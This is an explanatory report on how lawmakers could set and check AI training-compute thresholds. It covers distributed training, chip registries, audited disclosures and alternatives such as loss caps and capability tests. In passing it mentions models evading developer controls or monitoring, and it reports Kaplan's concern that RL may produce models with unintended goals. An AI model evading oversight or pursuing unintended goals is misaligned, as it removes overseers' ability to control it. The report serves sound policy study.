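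Lawmakers would therefore need a cut-off, and each option has a weakness. New York's $5 million limit was simple, but it would have exempted the student in the worked example, and $5 million buys more operations every year. A limit based on the share of training tokens would miss some of the most effective distillation. R1's examples totaled perhaps 4 billion tokens, about 0.02% of the text used to pretrain the 32-billion-parameter student's base model, yet they greatly improved its reasoning. A 1% limit would exempt that student but cover the one in the worked example, which took 10% of its tokens from a teacher.

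A rule could instead depend on intent, adding a teacher's compute to the student's count only if the developer chose to query that teacher or bought its outputs. The developer's records and payments would show which teachers count. But a company could publish its own teacher's outputs and then train on them as public data. The rule would also still require the teacher's total compute, which an outsider doesn't have. A regulator could avoid needing that total by having the student inherit only the teacher's legal status, as New York's original act did, provided that the status is public.

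Even with a good cut-off, the inherited total would track the teacher's capability better than the student's. A student with 1.5 billion parameters would inherit the same 4.8×10^25 FLOP as one with 30 billion, although DeepSeek's results suggest the smaller one would be much weaker.

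## Who could check a total that is spread over many sites?

Only the developer can currently add up the compute used across many sites. Cloud companies and chip makers have parts of the record, and regulators have at most a figure that the developer sent them. To check that figure, an outsider would need audited logs of what the developer's known chips did, as well as registries, inspections or informants to find out whether the developer used any others.

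### Who sees what today

| Who | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's size, the tokens processed at each stage, hours on its own and rented chips | The compute behind data it bought from others |
| Cloud company | Which chips each customer rented, for how long, how busy they were and how much traffic they sent | The customer's work elsewhere and, usually, the model's size and token counts |
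| Chip maker | How many chips it sold, and to whom | What the chips compute, and who rents them |
| European Commission | The developer's estimate and method, if the developer notifies it | The logs behind the estimate, unless it investigates |
| State agencies in California, New York and Illinois | Transparency and incident reports | The compute total |

A small change to the earlier ledger shows why the cloud companies' records aren't enough. Suppose the model has 80 billion active parameters instead of 300 billion, and the developer rents each pool of hardware from a different company:

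- The company that hosts pretraining supplies 9.6×10^24 FLOP.
- The company that hosts the RL learner supplies 2.4×10^24.
- The company that hosts the rollout workers supplies 8×10^23.

The total is 1.28×10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold of 10^25, but no single company supplied that much. The first company couldn't even be sure of its own share. It would know it had rented out about 6.7 million H100-hours, which at 20% to 60% of top speed is between 4.8×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP. Ordinary monitoring tools wouldn't narrow the range much, since they record only how long each chip was busy.

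Anyone calculating the total would have to match the customer's name across all three companies and establish that the three jobs were for the same model. The companies compete and have no general duty to pool their records. When a developer such as Google trains on its own chips in its own data centres, no cloud company holds any of the record.

Independent researchers can estimate a developer's overall computing capacity, but not the total used to train one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, but combines the computing they use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) adds that the capacity a developer uses differs from what it owns, since some developers mostly rent.

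### One developer with many sites, or many participants

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at distant sites, while in decentralised training a community supplies the chips and no central organisation coordinates the work. The paper classes OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as distributed and INTELLECT-1 as decentralised, although it notes that no training network had yet become fully decentralised. Most still relied on one server to merge the updates or on one organisation to assign the work.

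They see four risks for governments:

- **Compute structuring.** Methods such as DiLoCo make it more practical to divide a run among several cloud companies, each of which sees only a modest job.
- **Proliferation.** More groups could train capable models, which would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' weights stopped doing so.
- **Detectability.** Governments can easily find a very large data centre, but not many small ones.
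- **Shutdownability.** This is the ability to stop a model's training or use if the model proves dangerous. A network of equal participants carries on when some of them leave, and it has no operator whom a government could order to stop.

Kryś and colleagues think compute still matters. Training spread over many sites needs as many chips as training at one site, so they expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to keep working. They also see benefits in decentralised training, such as learning from private data that never leaves its owner.

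A company that trains at several of its own sites has complete records but may not want to share them, so its total can be hard to check. Open networks have been fairly transparent so far. For example, Covenant-72B's developers published its size and token count, so anyone can work out its total. But if such a network passed a threshold, it might be hard to find a person with a duty to report it.

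Kryś and colleagues think investigators might detect compute structuring by comparing how much data each group of chips sends and which internet addresses it exchanges data with. That would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information. Know-your-customer rules, which require cloud companies to verify who is renting large amounts of compute, would also help. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that work on such rules was moving too slowly.

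### The 2024 forecast and the reply

In autumn 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball predicted trouble for compute thresholds in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He uses "decentralized" for any training across several data centres, even if one company owns them all. Ball already doubted that thresholds would last. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small firms. Raising the threshold would exempt models as capable as those it once covered, because developers also learn to do more with the same compute.

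He thought that training across data centres would make matters worse, because a developer could hide the full scale of a run. He especially criticised know-your-customer rules that apply only above a certain amount of compute. Anyone who wants to avoid such a rule knows how small to keep each part of a run.

Ball didn't know whether developers could split a run between data centres with different owners, how many sites they could use, or whether different kinds of chips could work together. He said the scenario he forecast might never become possible.

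Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that such fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies owned enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across many sites, and governments could track those companies' chip purchases. Companies that rent out chips know which customers use many of them, and a programme for sharing that information could expose a customer who split a training run among several providers. Secret sites would also need large fibre-optic links, and the construction would be easy to notice.

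Later training runs have answered some of Ball's technical doubts about scattered training, at least at small scale. Covenant-72B's participants trained it over the internet on chips from many owners, and Google combined two types of its own chips in one small run. Covenant-72B's participants needed no dedicated cables, which also weakens the argument about fibre. But its training compute was far below the European threshold.

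Heim and Pilz have been right about the most capable models. A handful of large companies train them, and training runs over the internet are still far behind, as Epoch AI expected. But Heim and Pilz's reassurance also depended on governments collecting the information. Governments know which companies to watch but still have no independent way to check the companies' compute totals.

Compute thresholds have weakened since 2024, mainly because developers learn to do more with the same compute, which is Ball's older argument. A perfect record of the compute used at every site would not have put most of Anthropic's 2026 models above the American threshold.

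### Finding chips that nobody declared

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that many small sites, each below every proposed limit for registering a cluster, could together exceed all the existing thresholds, at a cost penalty that grows with scale. The estimate comes from a simulator whose efficiency figures rest on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, so it is least certain for the largest runs. Rahman thinks the extra cost deters developers now but might not if regulation became much stricter.

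He then rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them. The ratings are his own judgement, not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
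| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

Rahman rejects bandwidth caps even though he rates them highly against private groups. A cap low enough to matter would cut ordinary households' speeds far below today's, which voters would not accept. Regulators also couldn't audit every broadband customer, and a fast connection costs very little next to a site's chips. Traffic monitoring does even worse because most internet traffic is encrypted. A monitor can see only how much data moves and where it goes, and the amounts are too ordinary to stand out.

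A **chip registry** would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire an AI chip. It works well against scattered training, which needs more chips to produce the same model. It would also show the most compute each owner could have used. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for 100 days can't exceed 1.7×10^25 FLOP on 16-bit numbers, or about twice that on 8-bit ones, so the registry alone would show that an owner with no other chips was below the American threshold. For a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, the maximum is far too high to be useful.

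The registry would also have to be nearly complete. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. If the registry missed 1% of them, the missing chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks at 40% of top speed. This worst case assumes that one developer controls all the missing chips and loses no efficiency to the distance between them. Training methods that combine old and new chips make the gap more serious because a run could use both registered and unregistered hardware.

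**Location checks** would show whether registered chips are where their owners report them to be. In a method that Rahman attributes to Brass and Aarne, a server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. A signal in fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km, because the signal has to travel there and back. Several servers would narrow the area further. If many chips stopped answering at once, that would also be a warning.

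Rahman also describes chips that stop working unless the authorities renew a licence, and chips that can communicate at high speed only with an approved group. He thinks the communication restriction would block DiLoCo directly. Whether it would depends on where designers set the speed limit, because DiLoCo is mainly designed to work over slow links.

So far, limits on clusters, such as the 16 H100s in the strictest treaty proposal, count only speed. But a site's memory determines how large a model it can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Rahman would also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Developers who stayed below both limits would have to train smaller models on more text than is useful, or split each model between sites and accept losses from compressing the data sent between them. He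 estimates that they would need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality, and that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about 50% more. A typical research workstation or eight-chip server would be well below the memory limit.

**Whistleblower rewards.** A training run spread over many sites needs people to buy, install and maintain equipment at each one, and any of them could report it. Rahman proposes rewarding people who report unauthorised runs. His model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to create a similar programme for illegal chip exports. Rahman thinks rewards would do little against states because an American reward has little reach inside a foreign government's project.

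Rahman suggests short-notice inspections like those the United States and Russia carried out at each other's nuclear sites. Inspecting one site could provide evidence about the others, but the rest of the network might keep training, so he recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. He also suggests auditing suspicious purchases of computing hardware, much as banks have to look for customers who split a large transaction into small ones to stay below a reporting limit.

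The measures also reinforce one another. For example, a memory limit forces a developer to use more sites, which means more purchases to trace and more employees who might disclose the training run.

### Verified compute disclosures

A regulator needs to find hidden chips and also know what the declared chips did. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that works on AI forecasting and policy, proposed regular reports on how a company uses its compute, checked by outside auditors (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). The auditors would have to verify that the compute they can see is used as claimed, and that the company isn't using compute they can't see. Lifland has medium confidence in the overall case.

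The proposal aims to let companies prove that they are slowing AI development, but its records would also help with a threshold. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the chip type, the hours used, the time and the person or account responsible.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours.
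3. AI tools and staff sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't, such as serving customers or safety research. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle.
4. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of projects.
5. An outside auditor checks the result.

Their sample log includes a made-up research job that took 96,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. By Rahman's figures, a GB200 has a peak speed of about 2.25×10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, or 2.3 times that of an H100, so the job comes to about 218,000 H100-equivalent hours. At 40% of peak speed, it would have performed about 3.1×10^23 FLOP. Auditors would need each job's utilisation and numeric precision, as well as the conversion ratio, to calculate that FLOP figure.

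Dean and Larsen think the basic version is too weak to stop a company that wants to mislead. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6%, even if the company had strong incentives to cheat. They published the proposal quickly, and in the newsletter version, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

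A 6% error spread evenly over all jobs would change a total of 4.8×10^25 FLOP by about 3×10^24, well inside the European Commission's 30% margin. But the whole error could also come from one large job missing from the count. A company running a million H100s at 40% of top speed performs about 4.8×10^26 FLOP in two weeks. Six percent of that is 2.9×10^25 FLOP, almost three times the European threshold. An audit accurate enough to show a company slowing its research could still miss a model that the law covers.

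To apply a threshold, regulators would also need the log to show which model each job helped to make. The proposed log records the model for inference, but only the code and datasets for research and training. The proposal counts rollouts as internal inference, so one model's pretraining and RL would appear in different categories. Regulators could fix this by requiring the company to label every job with the model it helped to make. They could then add up a model's compute across all the company's sites, as long as the company also logged jobs on rented chips.

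### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind. In September 2026 it released a snapshot of its compute allocation and called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams, so that they can monitor measures such as the safety share.

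In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported spending $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development. It estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Dean and Larsen want compute disclosures to move into channels like this, where a false statement has legal consequences.

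These figures are too coarse to check any one model. By the 2024 estimate, 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $70 million in chip time. Anthropic spent more than $4.45 billion on research compute in those six months, taking "mostly" to mean more than half, so $70 million is less than 2% of that spending. A model's training compute could rise from half the American threshold to twice it without visibly changing the company's accounts. The safety share is a percentage for a single week and includes no model totals.

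### What governments could use now

| Tool | Could it start now? | What it would establish about a model's total |
|---|---|---|
| Declared total | Yes. The EU already requires it above 10^25 FLOP | The developer's own figure, under its own reading of the rules |
| Shared cloud records | Yes, if providers agree or a law requires it | Chip-hours that one customer rented from all participating providers |
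| Chip registry | Yes, for ownership that companies report | The most that an owner's registered chips could have done |
| Location checks | Only on chips with suitable firmware, so mostly future ones | Where registered chips are, and which sites to inspect |
| Memory limit | Yes | Nothing directly, but it would bring more sites into the registry |
| Whistleblower rewards | Yes | Possibly that a site or a whole run is missing from the total |
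| Inspections | Yes, with legal powers or a treaty | What one site contains and what its records show |
| Audited logs | Yes, once companies build the logging systems | Chip-hours by type of work, and by model if jobs carry a label |
| Technical proof of what chips computed | Not yet at scale | Whether the chips really ran the jobs in the log |

Current chips lack the location and licensing functions that Rahman describes, and companies can't add them later unless the chips already have the right firmware. Even if manufacturers built these functions into every new chip, chips already in use would run without them until they wore out.

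Proof of what chips computed is the least developed of these tools. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed it at a workshop held by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), lists several approaches. One is recomputation, in which an auditor repeats a sample of the work and compares the results. Another is sensors that measure a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use. Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer prove a statement about a calculation without revealing the data. All of these approaches aim to let outsiders check a claim without unrestricted access to the model or the data centre.

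David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that workload verification tools aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty that paused training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

Recomputation already works in one narrow setting. In INTELLECT-2, validators reran a sample of the rollouts that outside contributors had submitted, and could tell whether they came from the correct model. This catches contributors who claim work they didn't do. But a regulator worried about thresholds needs to find jobs that a developer left out of its log, and rerunning the logged jobs can't reveal those.

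## What could be used beside or instead of a single compute number?

Lawmakers could lower the compute threshold, regulate large AI companies whatever they train, test finished models, set a threshold for pretraining loss, or count the computation a model uses while answering. Spreading training across sites barely affects company size, test results or loss, because none of them depends on where the chips are. But rules based on company size miss small developers with capable models, a loss threshold misses capability gained through reinforcement learning, and no one can fully test a model before it exists. Most of the proposals keep a compute threshold and add something to it.

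### A lower line for large developers

Anthropic wants to move the American threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the text of its proposal, the *Advanced AI Framework*, which it wrote mainly for the federal government. The obligations would apply to a developer that meets both of these tests:

- It develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

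These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

The framework does not define which operations count toward 10^25, so a developer could still argue about rollouts and synthetic data. The lower threshold makes those arguments matter less for leading models. A developer whose model took 1.1×10^26 FLOP has to leave only 9% of the operations out of its count to get below 10^26, while one whose model took 7×10^25 would have to leave out 86% to get below 10^25, which is hard to do by interpreting the rules narrowly or forgetting a rented site.

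Finding a hidden run gets harder, though. Five thousand H100s running at 40% of top speed perform 10^25 FLOP in about 58 days. A site of that size draws about 5 megawatts, so satellites may miss it.

Two federal draft bills are circulating, and they set different compute thresholds. In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had pitched a confidential draft bill to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed this and said the bill represents its June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, negotiated the other, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Institute for Law & AI describes as a discussion draft they had not yet introduced. It keeps the states' 10^26 compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold to the definition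 of a frontier developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would be below that compute threshold.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has criticized the 10^25 figure twice. On 17 October he wrote that some of the draft bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that the bill would favour established companies, because rich laboratories can easily absorb costs that smaller firms and independent developers would also have to bear (reported by EconoTimes).

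Anthropic replies that the money test protects small firms. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told WIRED that it is "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". He is right about startups under the June text, which would exempt a firm with $20 million in revenue and a $50 million research budget, however much compute it used to train its model. But Sacks was criticising the confidential bill, whose wording may differ.

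Chip time for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024. If the price keeps halving every two years, it will be below $1 million in 2030, when any large software company could afford it. The compute test would then exclude few companies, so the law's reach would depend almost entirely on the money test. It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes an open model somebody else trained with 4×10^25 FLOP "develops" a model above the line. The framework relies on its yearly review to fix both problems, but the review works only if the agency is willing to raise the line.

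### Rules for companies instead of models

Entity-based rules apply to a developer because of its size, regardless of the size of any one model. Dean Ball, who in 2024 had predicted trouble for compute thresholds, argued for this approach with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

The proposals differ on how to measure a developer's size. In 2025, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggested a threshold of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. A year later the company had raised the revenue figure fivefold and dropped capital spending. A draft statute by Ball instead sets the threshold at 25 million monthly US users, averaged over a year. It counts users across similar products and companies under common control, so a developer can't stay below the threshold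 by splitting its service.

None of these figures depends on where training happens. The developer in the earlier example, who rented chips from three cloud companies so that none of them supplied 10^25 FLOP, still records all three bills in its accounts. The figures also don't depend on numeric precision, how rollouts are counted or whether a teacher model was used. Accountants already audit revenue and research spending at many companies, but nobody routinely audits FLOP.

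A laboratory with modest finances can still train a capable model. Suppose a laboratory earns $300 million a year and spends $500 million on research, which puts it below both of Anthropic's thresholds. If it puts a tenth of its research budget into one final training run, that $50 million would have bought about 7×10^25 FLOP at 2024 prices and would buy roughly 1.4×10^26 at today's. The laboratory could therefore train a model above the states' compute threshold and have no obligations under a rule based only on its size.

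Company rules also miss open networks, which may have no revenue, and government laboratories, which don't sell anything. Yet they cover firms whose AI work poses little catastrophic risk, such as a carmaker that spends $2 billion a year on self-driving software.

Laws could also put duties on companies other than the developer. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that California's defunct SB 1047 also covered compute providers and auditors, while the later California and New York laws cover only developers. When training is spread over many sites, duties on compute providers would help a compute threshold more than they would help a company test, because they would produce a record at each rented site.

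### Testing the finished model

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, for example whether it can break into a computer network or guide someone through making a pathogen. A law could attach duties to the results instead of to compute. Anthropic's framework does this only in part, because it uses compute and money to decide who must run the tests. Anthropic adds that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the FLOP needed for a dangerous model falls.

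Running the tests takes little compute. A thousand tasks with ten attempts at each and 100,000 tokens per attempt come to a billion tokens. For a model with 300 billion active parameters, that is 6×10^20 FLOP, or about one eighty-thousandth of the training total in the earlier ledger. The expense is in the specialists who have to write tasks that the model has not seen, try hard to bring out its full ability and judge whether a score means real danger. Anthropic writes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

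OpenAI published its plan for federal rules eight days before Anthropic published its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it explained how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would do the assessing.

The choice of evaluator is another weak point, since a developer could choose a lenient one. Anthropic's framework suggests that an agency rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, and that an industry fund pay them. The draft bill appears looser. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of Politico's report, laboratories may pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

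The response to a bad test result matters as much as the test. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The bill leaves out automated AI research, the fourth risk in Anthropic's June list. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

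The hardest objection to testing is that it can't start until a model exists. By the time an evaluator finds a dangerous ability, the developer may have used the model internally for weeks, and a thief may have copied it. Developers can reduce the delay by testing snapshots of the model during training. Anthropic's framework also calls for reports on internal models that are much riskier than the public ones.

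Scattering the training does not change a company's test results, since the finished model is the same wherever the chips were. But when Covenant-72B was trained on an open network, about 20 groups held a full copy of the model in each round. Testing before release assumes that only the developer has the model until then, which is never true in such a network.

### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore compare how well their models predict. The measure comes from the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

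loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until they reach a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, as if choosing among four equally likely tokens, has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

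Loss suits scattered training because an auditor with the pretrained model and a fixed sample of text can measure it without knowing which chips trained the model. For a model with 300 billion active parameters, measuring loss on 100 million tokens takes 6×10^19 FLOP, or under three hours on 16 H100s at 40% of top speed. Loss also reflects the penalty for training at distant sites, which a FLOP total misses. If eight sites produce a slightly worse model than one cluster would have with the same FLOP, its loss is slightly higher. A developer can track loss during pretraining and stop before the limit, and Kaplan notes that loss helps forecast how strong the finished model will be.

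His main objection, that loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning (RL), is well supported. Judging by OpenAI's own figures, a limit based on loss could miss a lot. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which is nearly three years older.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, is the one attempt to put a number on the gap. Ivanov compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the same held under a cap, models would take two years to make about one year's progress at the current rate. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, especially once a cap had pushed all of their developers' effort into RL and longer reasoning.

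Kaplan also expects a cap to cause that shift, which he considers dangerous because he thinks RL is more likely to produce models with unintended goals. Anthropic's models practise on thousands of simulated tasks, called RL environments, and the company has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

A developer could also game the limit while giving up almost no capability, because, as Kaplan warns, changes in training can make the loss worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, for the AI Futures Project) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but because it gives every Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite. Auditors would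 notice that, but a subtler version would be harder to detect. If a model gave a probability of one in a billion to a kind of token that makes up a thousandth of the text, its loss would rise by about 0.02 (assuming the usual natural logarithms), which is roughly a year of OpenAI's progress at its pace before 2026.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit held, and a company that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could jump ahead. Lorica takes the same point from Kaplan's article. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that this concern applies to most ways of slowing AI down.

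They still support the proposal. An overhang is bad on balance only if the later burst outweighs the time gained, and they think an imperfect standard could improve as people found the tricks. They are least reassuring about RL, because they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter models despite the cap. They would add limits on unused algorithmic progress and have a neutral third party judge compliance. Pachocki does not name such a party.

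Losses are also hard to compare between companies. Developers split text into tokens differently, so equally good predictions can produce different losses, and Mowshowitz thinks this makes regulation hard. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this fairly easily with a shared dataset. An auditor would still have to make sure that the pretrained model it measured was the one the developer went on to use. OpenAI's figures also come from a small sample, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the recent drop in loss is partly an artefact of the measurement.

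Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. 凤凰网 reports that he sees these measures as compatible with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for legislation, including a legal speed limit on AI systems building the next AI. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026). Such a limit covers what a company does with a model after training, so the number of training sites doesn't matter.

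### Counting computation while answering

A training threshold counts only the computation done before anyone uses the model. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws were relying on larger pretraining as the route to better AI just as companies were turning to models that reason while answering.

*Beyond Training* cites four ways to get a leading model with a modest training compute total: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and spending far more computation on each answer. A good enough counting rule could include the earlier compute behind existing models and reused parts, but no rule that counts only training compute can include the extra computation spent on answers.

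An inference threshold would track capability better if it applied to each task rather than to a company's total inference, which mostly reflects popularity. A service that writes a billion answers a day, each with 50,000 tokens of reasoning from the 300-billion-parameter model, uses 3×10^25 FLOP daily and would pass the European training threshold every eight hours. A user who makes 1,000 such attempts at one hard problem and keeps the best uses about 3×10^19 FLOP, a thousand times as much as a single attempt. But users could evade a per-task limit by dividing the attempts among many accounts, a small-scale form of compute structuring.

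*Beyond Training* examines 20 mechanisms for this stage, which monitor the use of models, verify what providers report about it, or enforce limits. It rates 15 as already having a technical basis in commercial products. The rating means that a large provider runs something similar, but not necessarily that a regulator could rely on it. One author assigned the ratings, and a second person who checked seven agreed exactly on five.

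None of the 20 would work against a capable state that runs its own models. Someone who fine-tunes a model can also remove its built-in controls, though controls on the provider's platform may survive. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who run models, as some propose for those who train them, but this would be harder because inference involves huge numbers of small automated requests, while training involves a few large customers with long jobs. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than recording training runs.

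Scattered hardware weakens this option most. Sixteen H100s running at 10% of top speed could make the 1,000 attempts in about five hours, in any office that had the model's weights, and no cloud company would have a record of it. *Beyond Training* therefore keeps training compute as a first screen for which models to watch, and adds controls on the use of models served by large providers.

### The options compared

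| Option | When the figure is available | Cost | Ease of checking | Dependence on where the hardware is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold at 10^26 | Before training | Low | Hard; needs records from every site | High |
| Compute threshold at 10^25 | Before training | Low for each model, but more models to review | Hard; smaller sites are enough | High |
| Revenue or research spending | Before training | Very low | Easy for companies with audited accounts | None, but misses open networks |
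| Capability tests | After training, or on snapshots | High, mostly for expert staff | Needs skilled evaluators with access to the model | None for companies; open networks can't test before release |
| Limit on pretraining loss | During pretraining | Very low | Easy to measure; tricks are harder to spot | None |
| Computation while answering | Only once people use the model | High and continuous | Possible at large providers, very hard on private chips | Very high |

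A law can combine several of these, and the word that joins them matters. Anthropic's framework joins compute and money with "and". The alternative is "or". Applied to four invented developers, the same two lines (10^25 FLOP, and $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research) give different results:

| Developer | Both tests required | Either test enough |
|---|---|---|
| Large company: $5 billion in revenue, model at 7×10^25 FLOP | In | In |
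| Mid-sized laboratory: $300 million in revenue, $500 million in research, model at 1.4×10^26 FLOP | Out | In |
| Carmaker: $2 billion in AI research, largest model at 10^24 FLOP | Out | In |
| Open network: no revenue, model at 2×10^25 FLOP | Out | In, if anyone can find a responsible person |

Joining the criteria with "and" addresses Sacks's complaint about small firms but leaves out the mid-sized laboratory, whose model used the most compute of the four. Joining them with "or" covers that laboratory but also the carmaker, which a regulator could release after a short review. Under the three state laws, the mid-sized laboratory would have to produce a transparency report but would not have to publish a safety framework, because its revenue is below $500 million.
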